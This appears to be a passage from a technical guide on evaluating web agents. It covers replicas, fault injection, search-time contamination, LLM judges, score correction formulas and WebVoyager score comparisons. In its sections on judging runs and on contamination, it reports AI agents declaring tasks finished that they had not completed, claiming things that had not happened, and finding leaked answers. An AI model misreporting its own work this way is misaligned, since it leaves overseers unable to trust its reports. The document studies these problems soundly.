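A snapshot preserves what one observer saw at one time, so the answer still depends on that observer. In the notation from the start, every run on the snapshot gets f(q, o₁, t₁), where o₁ and t₁ are the observer and time of the visit that produced it. If the answer key comes from the same snapshot, it matches what the agent is shown, and the judge no longer fails an agent for reading the page correctly. But the score only measures how well the agent serves that one visitor.

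Suppose the annotator in Columbus had saved the Chicago hotel's page in March. The agent running in Frankfurt in October would read $180, report it and pass. But no customer in Frankfurt would get that price, and the agent would never have to handle the euro price or the consent banner. If a crawler in the Frankfurt data centre had saved the page instead, the copy might include the CAPTCHA, and every agent tested on it would encounter that CAPTCHA.

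Web archivists ran into this problem before web agents existed. In *A Method for Identifying Personalized Representations in Web Archives*, Kelly, Brunelle and colleagues (2013) point out that two people who click the same link at the same moment can see different content, so an archive has no single true copy to keep. Their prototype adds information about the visitor's environment to archive files, so that a reader can browse the copies by environment as well as date. A later talk, *What You See No One Saw* (Kelly, Poole and colleagues, 2025), proposes preserving the web as different types of user would see it.

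If the agent's users live in Ohio and Germany, an evaluator can save one set of pages from each place and write a separate answer key for each. Each set should include the same record of the visit as a live run. Saving every page twice from the same place also gives a noise baseline, which can't be measured once the site has changed.

A saved page may still change with the agent's browser, because its saved scripts can read the clock, the language and the window size. A booking calendar saved in March may open on October if the agent runs in October. The evaluator therefore also has to keep those settings the same in every run.

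### Why public archives run out of pages

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine could serve as a free source of dated snapshots for a huge number of pages, but its copies are often incomplete. *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (2022) explains that archives don't capture every image, script and other file that a page needs. The main page and its files may also come from different dates, which can produce a page that no visitor ever saw, such as one with a product description from March beside a price from June.

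Public web archives mostly lack logged-in pages. *Framework for Aggregating Private and Public Web Archives* (Kelly, Nelson and Weigle, 2018) notes that these archives can't capture private pages or personalised ones such as Facebook's.

An agent needs a saved page for every click, unlike someone looking up a single old article. If 95% of the links it follows lead to a usable copy, a ten-click task stays inside the archive about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Searches and filters make this worse because they produce addresses that crawlers are unlikely to have saved.

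### Replicas that people build

A replica can respond to searches, accept orders and record what the agent did. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, imitates 11 well-known services, including Amazon, Airbnb, Gmail and Uber, and sets 112 tasks on them. The replicas have fixed data, dates and time zones, start with the user logged in and leave out CAPTCHAs. The agent's changes stay in its own browser's storage, which the evaluator can clear by opening a special address. The software judges an action by comparing the storage before and after the run.

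This design removes nearly every source of variation that the earlier sections describe. All agents visit as the same user on the same date, and no site refuses them. REAL is therefore useful for comparing how well agents plan and click, but its scores don't measure how an agent handles a refusal or a page in another language.

Replicas also need maintenance. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the map site in WebArena stopped showing search results for places in April 2025. The paper also checks WebArena's answer keys by examining the 229 tasks, out of 684 non-map tasks, that three different agents all failed. The task or its scoring was at fault in 134 of them, about 20% of the 684, so a perfect agent would score only about 80%. But such errors don't change over time, so one person can correct them for everyone.

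Some commercial agents can't reach a replica on a researcher's own machine. Miyai and colleagues tried to test OpenAI's Operator on WebArena but couldn't establish a secure connection. Garg and colleagues host their sites publicly, which makes such problems less likely.

### Replicas that AI systems build

Building sites by hand limits how many a benchmark can contain. In *WebForge*, Yuan and colleagues automate the whole process with AI agents. One agent plans a task and its solution, and a second builds a small website for the task using real product information, images and news text. A third adds irritations found on the real web, such as pop-up advertisements, cookie prompts and delays. The last agent follows the planned solution in a real browser and rejects the task if it can't reach the right answer within 50 steps.

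Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, solved 75.9% of them. The final check removes broken tasks, but because an AI agent performs it, it may also remove tasks that people can complete and AI agents can't. Real websites have many awkward controls, so a benchmark filtered this way could be easier than the web it imitates.

Unlike WebForge, whose sites don't correspond to particular real ones, *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from a real site's address. Its software explores the site, records what each page looks like before and after an action, and writes a local version that behaves the same way. A separate AI verifier then compares the copy with the recordings. If the copy differs from a recording, the software repairs it. If the recordings don't show how the site should behave, the software returns to the real site for more evidence.

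By October 2026 they had rebuilt 244 websites. The recorded model calls cost an average of $2.63 a site, although some calls had no recorded price. On five sites, Xie and colleagues compared their copies with those from WebHarbor, a project in which people and coding agents build replicas together:

| Measure | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity to the original (pixels) | 0.92 | 0.81 |
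| Functions present, of those checked | 75% | 80% |
| Interaction tests passed | 63.3% | 76.7% |

The automatic copies looked more like the originals but worked less well, so an evaluator should test the functions a task needs before trusting a copy that looks right. Automatic copying also has the observer problem, because the software can reproduce only the behaviour it encountered on its own visits. The copy will lack any price or menu that only other visitors would get.

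### The same tasks behind six different designs

When a live site changes its design, its products and prices usually change too, so a drop in an agent's score has several possible causes. An evaluator who owns the site can change one thing at a time.

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) varies the look and layout of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Each site has six versions that imitate different periods of web design, based on pages from the Internet Archive. Older versions may have a search box at the bottom of the page or lack a table of contents, while one modern version of the shop has pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and 231 tasks are the same in every version.

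Ishmam and Marino tested small open models that can read a page either as text or as a screenshot with numbered elements. The table gives each model's success rate on its worst and best versions, averaged over three runs.

| Model and input | Worst version (%) | Best version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 20.4 | 27.8 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 19.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, numbered screenshot | 2.6 | 21.4 |
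| Gemma-3 12B, HTML | 12.6 | 19.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B, accessibility tree | 15.2 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B, numbered screenshot | 7.4 | 14.8 |

People scored 97.1% on every version. Qwen's score on numbered screenshots was eight times as high on the best design as on the worst, although the site's information was the same. Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents relying on images are more vulnerable to redesigns. That holds for the Qwen models, but Gemma's scores varied about as much with text as with images. The smaller gaps need some caution because the test set has 103 tasks, so seven points is about seven tasks, and the best and worst of six scores would differ somewhat by chance.

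Agents trained on a single design did poorly on other designs. After training on only the oldest version, the text model Qwen-3 4B scored 23.0% on that version but 9.7% on the fifth, below the 18.8% it scored there before training. After training on the first five versions, it scored 29.7% on the sixth, which was not in its training data. A developer who trains and tests an agent on the same replica would miss this weakness.

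### Injecting failures

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) varies the connection instead of the site. Its software sits between the agent and the website, where it can delay a page, replace it with an error or add a pop-up. Neither the agent nor the benchmark needs changes, so the method works on live sites as well as replicas.

Kara and colleagues used it with agents built on GPT-4o, an old model by now. Network errors showed the agent an error page after a delay, and server errors returned the standard code 500. They then repeated the runs with an added instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. These are the success rates:

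| Benchmark | No fault (%) | Network error (%) | Network error, told to refresh (%) | Server error (%) | Server error, told to refresh (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 42.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |

Many agents simply gave up. On WebArena, the average run fell from 12.6 steps to about 3 after either kind of error. The WebVoyager agent coped better with server errors because its software sends it to Google when a page fails. Telling the agent to refresh almost cured the problem on WebVoyager but not on the replicas. (For server errors on WebVoyager, the paper's text gives a much smaller improvement than its table, so that figure is doubtful.)

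These results measure how badly an agent reacts to an error, not how much errors cost it in ordinary use. That also depends on how often errors occur. If 5% of WebArena tasks ran into a network error, the expected score would be

0.95 × 12.4% + 0.05 × 3.7% ≈ 12.0%

which is only 0.4 points below the score without faults. The evaluator would have to get the 5% from live sites, since a replica has no natural error rate.

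A fault can also lower an agent's score more on a replica than on a real site. When Kara and colleagues delayed some of the scripts that pages load, scores fell on the replicas WebArena and REAL but rose slightly on WebVoyager, which uses live sites. They suggest that real sites load so many scripts that delaying a few has little effect, while replicas load only a few. An evaluator should therefore repeat some of the fault tests on live sites before drawing conclusions about real use.

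### Do replica scores predict live scores?

Miyai and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between replicas and live sites. Their benchmark, WebChoreArena, has 532 tedious tasks on WebArena's replicas, such as adding up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts. They also wrote 70 chores for real websites and ran three models on both sets.

| Where the tasks ran | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
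|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas (532 tasks) | 48.3% | 36.8% | 3.4% |
| Real sites (70 tasks) | 31.4% | 24.3% | 5.7% |

The models finish in the same order on both. GPT-4o comes last by a margin large enough to trust. The order of the two stronger models is less certain on the real sites, where GPT-5 solved 22 of 70 tasks and Gemini solved 17. That difference could easily be luck, whereas a gap of 11.5 points on 532 tasks is very unlikely to be.

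Replica scores don't predict how high live scores will be. Both stronger models scored about a third lower on real sites, but GPT-4o scored slightly higher. The drop of a third can't be taken as the usual loss from moving to the live web, because the two sets contain different tasks and those on real sites may be harder. Miyai and colleagues also found that many real sites blocked the agents and that changing content made answers hard to verify. If sites had blocked a third of the tasks and nothing else had differed, the two stronger models' scores would have fallen by about as much.

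A cleaner test would run the same tasks on a real site and on a fresh copy of it, in the same week and from the same city. When a task succeeded only on the copy, the evaluator could then classify the failure on the real site by cause, such as a refusal, a pop-up or a function that works differently.

### When the web contains the answers

Live testing has another weakness that gets worse as a benchmark becomes popular. People copy its questions and answers onto websites, where an agent with a search tool can find them during the test. Researchers call this search-time contamination. It differs from the familiar problem of a model memorising test answers during training.

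Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured it on six sets of medical questions. They distinguish three kinds of leak:

- The search results include pages about the benchmark itself.
- The agent opens a page with the question's wording or source but not the answer.
- The agent opens a page with both the question and the answer.

They found the first kind by matching web addresses, the second by looking for long stretches of shared text, and the third by having a language model read the pages. Most of the tests used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches are visible. The table shows how often the agent opened a page with the answer, calculated from their counts, and its scores with and without search.

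| Benchmark | Questions with answer found (%) | Score without search (%) | Score with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Medbullets | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| MedQA | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9 | 28.4 | 40.6 |

On MedXpertQA, search raised the agent's score by 12 points, but the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. Even if the detector missed some leaks, copied answers can explain only a small part of that gain. On MedMCQA, the agent found leaked answers to a quarter of the questions, so copying could explain much more of the gain.

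Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores on questions from Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. This figure appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of a leak (20.8%). But those 77 may be harder for other reasons. The agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, so copying answers can't have added more than two points.

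A high leak rate doesn't always mean an inflated score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so leaks had little room to raise its score. The leak rate depends on where an agent searches. Another system, Valyu, had no leaks on those 100 questions, probably because it searches a narrower range of sources. On a benchmark made from PubMed articles, which it does search, its leak rate was 78%.

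To find out how much a leak mattered, an evaluator can block the leaking pages and run the affected questions again. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Its checks flagged 11 problems that a multi-agent version had solved in unintended ways. The system still solved eight of them with the leaks removed, so counting all 11 as failures would have understated its score. The rerun lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

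Tests can also leave traces on the web. A passage from Anthropic's account, quoted in the forum discussion *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, describes online shops that turn any search query into a permanent page, even when no product matches. An agent's searches can therefore stay online where later agents may find them. (Such traces can also help an agent recognise that it is being tested, which matters for safety evaluations.)

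All these measurements are of agents that answer questions. A leaked answer doesn't help an agent put a particular pair of shoes in a cart, for example, so benchmarks that test actions are probably much less affected by leaks.

Replicas prevent search-time contamination only if the agent can't also reach the open web. An agent that can inspect a page's code might also find the answer stored there, so Yuan and colleagues encrypt the data in WebForge's sites.

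### The case for each

The best argument for live testing is that live sites contain difficulties a replica's designers haven't thought of. REAL omits CAPTCHAs by design, and WebForge adds pop-ups and delays because its designers knew about them. A live site can also have a recent redesign, prices that depend on the visitor, or a content delivery network's new rule about bots, all of which are part of what an agent's users experience. Live benchmarks can also cover far more sites than hand-built replicas do.

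The best argument for controlled testing is that it lets an evaluator find out why a score changed. If an agent drops from 50% to 45% on live sites, the agent, the sites or the network may be responsible, and nobody can go back to last month's web to check. On a replica, the evaluator can rerun the old agent under the same conditions. Replicas also allow tests that would be impractical or harmful elsewhere, such as paying for a flight or having a product sell out at the last moment. Miyai and colleagues add that some tasks have no stable answer on a live site. The sum of hundreds of review scores, for example, may be out of date before a person has finished checking it.

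The two kinds of test measure different things, so the choice between them depends on how the score will be used.

| Purpose | Best environment | How to run it | What the score can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test: did a new version of the agent get worse? | Replica, or a snapshot if the tasks only involve reading | Reset before each run, and run the old version twice to get a noise baseline | Whether the agent copes with new designs or refusals |
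| Ranking of agents | Replica with several designs, plus a smaller set of live tasks | Give all agents the same tasks, and alternate them on the live sites | How often any of them would succeed for a user |
| Estimate of real-world performance | Live sites | Run from the users' locations, count lasting refusals as failures and check for leaked answers | Why the agent failed, unless someone reads the runs |

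When ranking agents, evaluators use live tasks to catch differences that a replica hides. For example, two agents may be equally good at using a shop's website, but the real shop may block one of them much more often. If the agents rank differently on the live site and the replica, the evaluator should publish both results.

Estimating real-world performance takes more live tasks than most teams expect. GPT-5's score of 31.4% on 70 tasks has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and halving that margin would take four times as many tasks, or 280. A team that can't run that many live tasks can still use a smaller set to look for kinds of failure that its replica lacks, and add any it finds to the replica.

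## Judging success without a fixed answer key

On a live site, an evaluator often can't write down the price of a room or the list of suitable recipes before the run, so someone has to decide afterwards whether the agent succeeded. A grader who opens the site to check may see a different page from the one the agent saw, because the grader is a different visitor and visits later.

If a grader in Columbus looks up the Chicago hotel a week after the agent's run in Frankfurt, the price can mislead them in the same ways as an outdated answer key. The correct answer is the one for the agent's own visit, f(q, o₂, t₂) in the earlier notation, so the judge should work from a record of the pages the agent loaded.

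Tasks that change something on the site need a further check, because an agent may flip a privacy switch and leave without saving, and its last screenshot will still look right. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that carry out their own checks, notes that a judge limited to a fixed record can't gather missing evidence such as the state of a live page. But a judge that returns to the site may, like a human grader, see a different page than the agent did, unless it uses the agent's own browser, account and network right after the run.

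### What to save from each run

Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 recorded failures and tested how much the verdicts depended on screenshots. Two language models judged every run, once with screenshots and once without. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of one model's verdicts and 13 of the other's. With screenshots, the models judged 14 and 10 runs to be successes that the benchmark had wrongly marked as failures, compared with 8 and 6 without them. Five runs could not be settled even with everything the benchmarks had released.

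They recommend releasing the actions, screenshots, tool outputs, timestamps and changes of state. Akkil and colleagues also save a video, the total time taken and the agent's final answer. Neither list includes the agent's location, which a judge needs to interpret a price or a "near me" result. A full record would contain:

| Evidence | What the judge can check with it |
|---|---|
| A screenshot at every step | Whether the agent reached a page that showed the answer |
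| The page's text | Details below the visible part of the screen |
| Web address, time and location of each visit | Which visitor's page this was |
| Actions and their results | Whether the agent set the filter or pressed "Save" |
| Requests that the browser sent | Which dates and filters the site received |
| The final answer | Whether the agent reported what the page showed |
| Account state before and after | Whether the run changed anything |

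Saved requests can contain passwords and login tokens, so the evaluator should remove these before publishing the record.

### Checking by rule

The simplest rule compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Rigid versions of this rule can reject correct answers. In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker marked the answer wrong. Dong and colleagues found errors like this in 5 of the 23 WebArena failures they examined. AssistantBench instead gives partial credit for words the answer shares with the stored one.

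A language model can also compare the agent's answer with the reference answer. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a model with access to the reference answer agreed with people in 48 of 50 cases. But only seven of those answers were correct, so the test gives little evidence of how often the model rejects a correct answer. Any mistake in the reference answer also carries over into the model's judgment.

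When a task ends in an action and there is no answer to compare, an evaluator can check which pages and elements the agent reached along the way. Pan and colleagues do this in Mind2Web-Live, their set of live tasks. This method requires someone to keep the checks up to date.

Rules based on the site's own records are the most exact. WebPageBench's mock sites log each choice an agent makes in the interface. For a task about a hotel in Zurich, the log must show the right city, check-in date, check-out date and number of guests, and then the results page. An agent passes only if it meets every condition, so one that buys the right train ticket on the wrong tariff scores zero even though it meets six of the seven conditions.

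The log also shows that agents' own reports are unreliable. Emelyanov and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-luna, run with the OpenManus harness, declared all 152 tasks finished when it had completed 59% of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, run with the OpenHands harness, completed 57% of the tasks but declared only 46% finished.

Reading the software's state is also more accurate than looking at screenshots. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that inspected the application's state matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 runs, compared with 95 for a language model. An evaluator can't install such a program on somebody else's website, so the nearest substitute on a live site is the list of requests the agent's browser sent.

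Even on its own sites, WebPageBench doesn't check the order of events, so it can't distinguish two tasks that require the same steps in a different order.

### How far people agree

People can judge tasks that no rule covers, but they disagree when a task is vague. Akkil and colleagues give the example "search for the latest preprints about quantum computing". One annotator may pass an agent that has run the search, while another expects the agent to open a paper and report it.

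For Emergence WebVoyager, annotators agreed 95.9% of the time. Two researchers reviewed each task independently, and each task came with written criteria that listed acceptable variations in the answer and the interactions it required. The tasks themselves were also clearer:

- Each names the website to use, and finishing the task elsewhere counts as a failure.
- The verb matches the intention, so "book a hotel" became "find a hotel" where nobody wanted a reservation.
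- Dates and clock times are explicit, and fixed rules cover retries and CAPTCHAs.

The revised hotel task still asks for a "highly-rated" hotel, so annotators can only tell from the written criteria which ratings count. Akkil and colleagues didn't test which of these measures mattered most. Some of the measures also create agreement simply by imposing a rule. For example, annotators can easily agree to fail an agent that used the wrong website, even if a user would have been happy with the answer.

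Agreement was lower in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), where pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of verdicts about agents that operate phones. That study used different tasks, so the written criteria may not explain the whole gap.

Annotators who agree may also both have missed something. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had people judge runs first alone and then after seeing an automatic judge's reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures the annotators had overlooked. But some annotators may have deferred to the automatic judge, so an evaluator who wants independent human labels should collect them before showing annotators its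 output.

Checking only some of the results by hand can bias the score. Browser Use's developers had people review only the WebVoyager runs that their automatic judge marked "failure" or "unknown". Because the runs marked "success" weren't reviewed, corrections could only raise the score.

### WebJudge's three steps

Human grading is slow, so most live benchmarks use a language model. Xue and colleagues built WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web. It works in three steps:

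1. A model reads the task and lists its key points. For the Chicago hotel these might be the hotel's name, a double room and the night of 14 November.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge discards those below a threshold.
3. The model reads the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

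The second step is a compromise between two earlier designs. A judge called Autonomous Evaluation received only the last screenshot, which may not show a filter that the agent set ten steps earlier. WebVoyager's judge received all the screenshots, which can be too many for a model to handle when a run lasts a hundred steps. *FocusMem* (2026) describes WebJudge's current settings, which keep screenshots rated 3 or higher, up to 50.

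In the 2025 tests, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs when it used OpenAI's o4-mini. With the same model, Autonomous Evaluation agreed with them on 79.5% and WebVoyager's judge on 78.7%. Xue and colleagues trace many of the WebVoyager judge's errors to agents' final answers, in which the agents sometimes claimed things that had not happened.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer. This keeps false claims from affecting its verdict, but it also means WebJudge can miss wrong answers in tasks that ask for information. An agent could open the right hotel page, give the user the price of the wrong room, and still pass. For such tasks, the evaluator should also compare the answer with the saved page.

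### Judges in 2026

More recent tests are less favourable to WebJudge. Rosset and colleagues compared it with their own judge, the Universal Verifier, on two sets of runs by the small agent Fara-7B. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench, and outside annotators labelled 106 on Online-Mind2Web.

| Judge and model | Runs from | Agreement with people (%) | Failures accepted (%) | Successes rejected (%) |
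|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | WebTailBench | 67 | 45 | 24 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | WebTailBench | 72 | 22 | 33 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | WebTailBench | 64 | 7 | 57 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | WebTailBench | 81 | 1 | 32 |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | Online-Mind2Web | 48 | 60 | 12 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | Online-Mind2Web | 64 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | Online-Mind2Web | 74 | 26 | 29 |
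| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | Online-Mind2Web | 88 | 8 | 31 |

Using a newer model made WebJudge stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. On WebTailBench, it accepted fewer failed runs but rejected more than half of the successful ones.

The Universal Verifier writes a checklist from the task before it reads the run, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence the criteria. For each item, it picks the most relevant screenshots and compares the agent's claims with them. It also looks for side effects that the user didn't request, such as an extra item in the cart. Its developers refined it on the WebTailBench runs, so the fairer test is Online-Mind2Web, where it rejected almost a third of the successful runs.

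The choice of judge can halve an agent's measured success rate. Of 594 WebVoyager runs by Fara-7B, WebVoyager's own judge passed 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier rated 37.9% as having achieved the user's goal.

Agreement alone is a poor guide to a judge's quality. The error rates in the table imply that only about 16% of the Online-Mind2Web runs succeeded, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with people 84% of the time. The Universal Verifier's 88% is only slightly higher, although it is far more useful. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

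κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 0 for the judge that marks every run as a failure, 0.26 for WebJudge with o4-mini, and 0.58 for the Universal Verifier. Human annotators scored 0.53 to 0.57 against each other on the same runs.

*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on new tasks covering 800 sites. WebJudge agreed with people on 71% of runs with GPT-4o, 75% with o4-mini and 81% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the agents succeeded so rarely that a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with people on 70% to 78% of runs, depending on the set of tasks.

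Their own judge, NavEval, reached 91.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reads the last screenshot, the agent's actions and the requests that the browser sent to the site. Software first removes irrelevant and random fields from the requests. A request can show that the agent searched for two guests when the screenshot shows only a list of hotels. WebJudge scored ten points lower with the same model, so the difference probably comes mostly from the design of the judges. But on a site that filters results inside the page, the browser may send no request for NavEval to read.

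More elaborate judges aren't always better. Wang, Gu and colleagues compared six judge designs on 931 runs by phone agents, testing each design with five models. Agreement with people ranged from 76% to 91%. A simple judge that read the actions and 48 evenly spaced screenshots did best, though its lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. WebJudge was 3.1 points less accurate than the simple judge and used 20 times as many tokens.

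Judges of nearly every design relied too much on the last screenshot, accepted any car park when the user had asked for the nearest, and missed changes that no screenshot showed. Switching judges could change an agent's rank by up to 13 places.

Some smaller checks give higher figures. In *StructAgent* (2026), a WebJudge-style judge on a newer open model matched human verdicts on 129 of 150 runs, accepting 7 failures and rejecting 14 successes. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge with a checklist for each task matched them on 97 of 100 phone-agent runs. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their judge's improvement to better checklists, so written criteria seem to help models as well as people.

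### From measured to true success

A judge's two kinds of error don't simply cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that links the true success rate p to the measured rate m:

m = s × p + e × (1 − p)

Here s is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and e is the share of failures that it accepts. Take a judge with s = 0.9 and e = 0.2, and two agents that truly succeed on 60% and 30% of tasks:

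| True rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.9 × 60% = 54% | 0.2 × 40% = 8% | 62% |
| 30% | 0.9 × 30% = 27% | 0.2 × 70% = 14% | 41% |

Suppose an automatic judge passes 20% of failed runs and rejects 10% of successful ones. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks would score 62%, and one that completes 30% would score 41%, so the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 21. An agent that never succeeds would score 20%. This judge would still agree with people on 86% of the first agent's runs and 83% of the second's, about the level that WebJudge reached in 2025. Its errors would raise the score of any agent that completes fewer than about 67% of its tasks and lower the score of any agent that completes more.

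An evaluator who knows s and e can reverse the formula:

p = (m − e) ÷ (s − e)

For the weaker agent this gives (0.41 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.30, as it should. In practice, people have to label a sample of runs to estimate s and e, and that adds uncertainty. With n runs scored by the judge, and a separate sample of n₁ successes and n₀ failures labelled by people, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as approximately

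[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² × e(1 − e)/n₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/n₁] ÷ (s − e)²

Suppose the judge scores 300 runs by the weaker agent, and people label another 100, of which 30 succeeded. The corrected score is then 30%, with a margin of about 13 points either way. The 100 human labels alone would give 30% with a margin of about 9 points, so with a judge this weak, the evaluator would do better to report only the human labels. If the judge made each kind of error only 5% of the time, the corrected score's margin would fall to about 7.5 points and the judge would be worth using.

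*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing s and e for another agent also assumes they stay the same, and that the correction becomes unstable when they are close together. These values do vary between agents. In 2025, WebJudge with o4-mini scored Claude Computer Use 3.7 nine points lower than human evaluators did, but Agent-E only one point lower.

A judge that makes more errors on one agent's runs than on another's can create a false ranking. If two agents both succeed half the time, and the judge passes 90% of each agent's successes but also 20% of the first agent's failures and 35% of the second's, the agents will score 55% and 62.5%. An evaluator comparing agents should therefore have people label a random sample of the runs the judge passed and the runs it failed for every agent.

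### When the page itself was unusual

A judge that sees only the agent's screenshots can't tell whether the site showed other visitors something different. If a hotel quotes agents a higher price than it quotes everyone else, the agent's answer will match its screenshots, and even a perfect judge will pass it. A stronger model or a second annotator wouldn't help, because they would see the same screenshots.

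To check whether the agent received the same page its user would have, the evaluator needs to visit the site at the time of the run, from the same city but with an ordinary browser, and repeat that visit to measure how much the page varies between identical visits. The evaluator can then report separately whether the agent read its page correctly and whether that page matched the user's.

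## Reading and comparing published scores

The location of a run, the handling of refusals, the edits to the tasks and the choice of judge can each move an agent's score by several points. Most published scores are a single percentage, and readers often set it beside another team's percentage without knowing any of these things. WebVoyager shows the problem best, because many developers have reported results on it. Akkil and colleagues collected eleven of them, all for agents from 2024 and 2025:

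| Agent | Tasks | Who judged the runs | Location | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's own agent | 643 | People and a model | Unknown | 44 (text), 57 (with images) |
| Wilbur | 643 | A model, from 1 screenshot | Unknown | 53 |
| Runner H | Unknown | A model, from 5 screenshots | USA | 67 |
| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | India | 73.2 |
| Agent-E with auto-validation | 643 | One person per task | India | 81.2 |
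| Convergence | 640 | A model, then people | Unknown | 82 |
| Project Mariner | Some removed | Three people per task | Unknown | 83.5 |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | A model | Unknown | 85.8 |
| Operator | Some removed | Unknown | Unknown | 87 |
| Browser Use | 588 | A model, with people rechecking failures | Unknown | 89 |
| Project Mariner with tree search | Some removed | Three people per task | Unknown | 90.5 |

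The scores range from 44% to 90.5%, but the order of the rows isn't a reliable ranking. Only three results include a location, and only four cover all 643 tasks.

Score differences are most informative when both results come from the same developer. Tree search, which lets an agent explore several lines of action, raised Project Mariner's score by 7 points, and both scores were judged the same way. Auto-validation, an automatic check that prompts the agent to correct its work, raised Agent-E's score by 8 points, with the same number of tasks, country and CAPTCHA rule in both runs. The websites may have changed between the two Agent-E runs, but those runs still differed in far fewer ways than Agent-E's and Skyvern's did.

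### Putting the removed tasks back

Browser Use's 89% is a share of 588 tasks, which makes about 523 successes. If the 55 removed tasks count as failures, the score on all 643 is 523 ÷ 643, or about 81%. If they count as successes, it is about 90%. The same calculation works for any result whose number of removed tasks is known:

| Agent | Published (%) | Removed tasks as failures (%) | Removed tasks as successes (%) |
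|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89.0 | 81.4 | 89.9 |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 85.8 | 84.7 | 86.0 |
| Convergence | 82.0 | 81.6 | 82.1 |
| Agent-E with auto-validation | 81.2 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Browser Use leads Agent-E by almost 8 points in the published figures, but by only 0.2 points if it would have failed all 55 tasks its developers removed. The real lead is probably between these two figures, since some of the removed tasks had become impossible and others were only difficult. Nobody outside the companies behind Project Mariner and Operator can do this calculation for those agents, because the companies didn't say how many tasks they removed.

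Without published per-task results, a reader can't compare two agents on only the tasks both attempted, but can check whether their ranges overlap. Browser Use's range contains all of Skyvern's, so these figures don't show which agent was better.

Scores on the same benchmark are still commonly based on different numbers of tasks. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues published a table that combines WebVoyager scores on 595 tasks, taken from the Fara-7B work, with their own scores on 588. They state both counts, so readers can adjust for the difference.

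### Operator's three scores

OpenAI reported that Operator, its 2025 browser agent, solved 87% of WebVoyager. Two research groups later measured much lower rates on other sets of tasks:

| | OpenAI | Emergence WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 87% | 68.6% | 61% |
| Tasks | WebVoyager, minus an unknown number | 535 revised and new tasks | 300 tasks on 136 sites |
| Judges | Unknown | Two researchers per task | At least two people per task, and a third if they disagreed |
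| Leaving the starting site | Allowed by WebVoyager's rules | Counts as failure if the task ends on the wrong site | Agents told not to use Google Search |
| CAPTCHAs | Unknown | A person may step in | Sites with strong bot protection left out |

The tasks, rules and judges changed along with the date and location of the runs, so the figures don't show which of these changes lowered the scores.

A rough calculation shows how much the new tasks could have lowered Operator's score. About 15% of the original WebVoyager tasks were easy factual questions. If Operator solved all of these and 87% of tasks overall, it solved (87 − 15) ÷ 85, or about 85%, of the rest. Akkil and colleagues replaced the easy tasks, and about 10% of the tasks in their benchmark require deeper reasoning, longer navigation or handling changing content. Even if Operator failed all of those harder tasks and solved 85% of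 the others, it would have scored about 76%.

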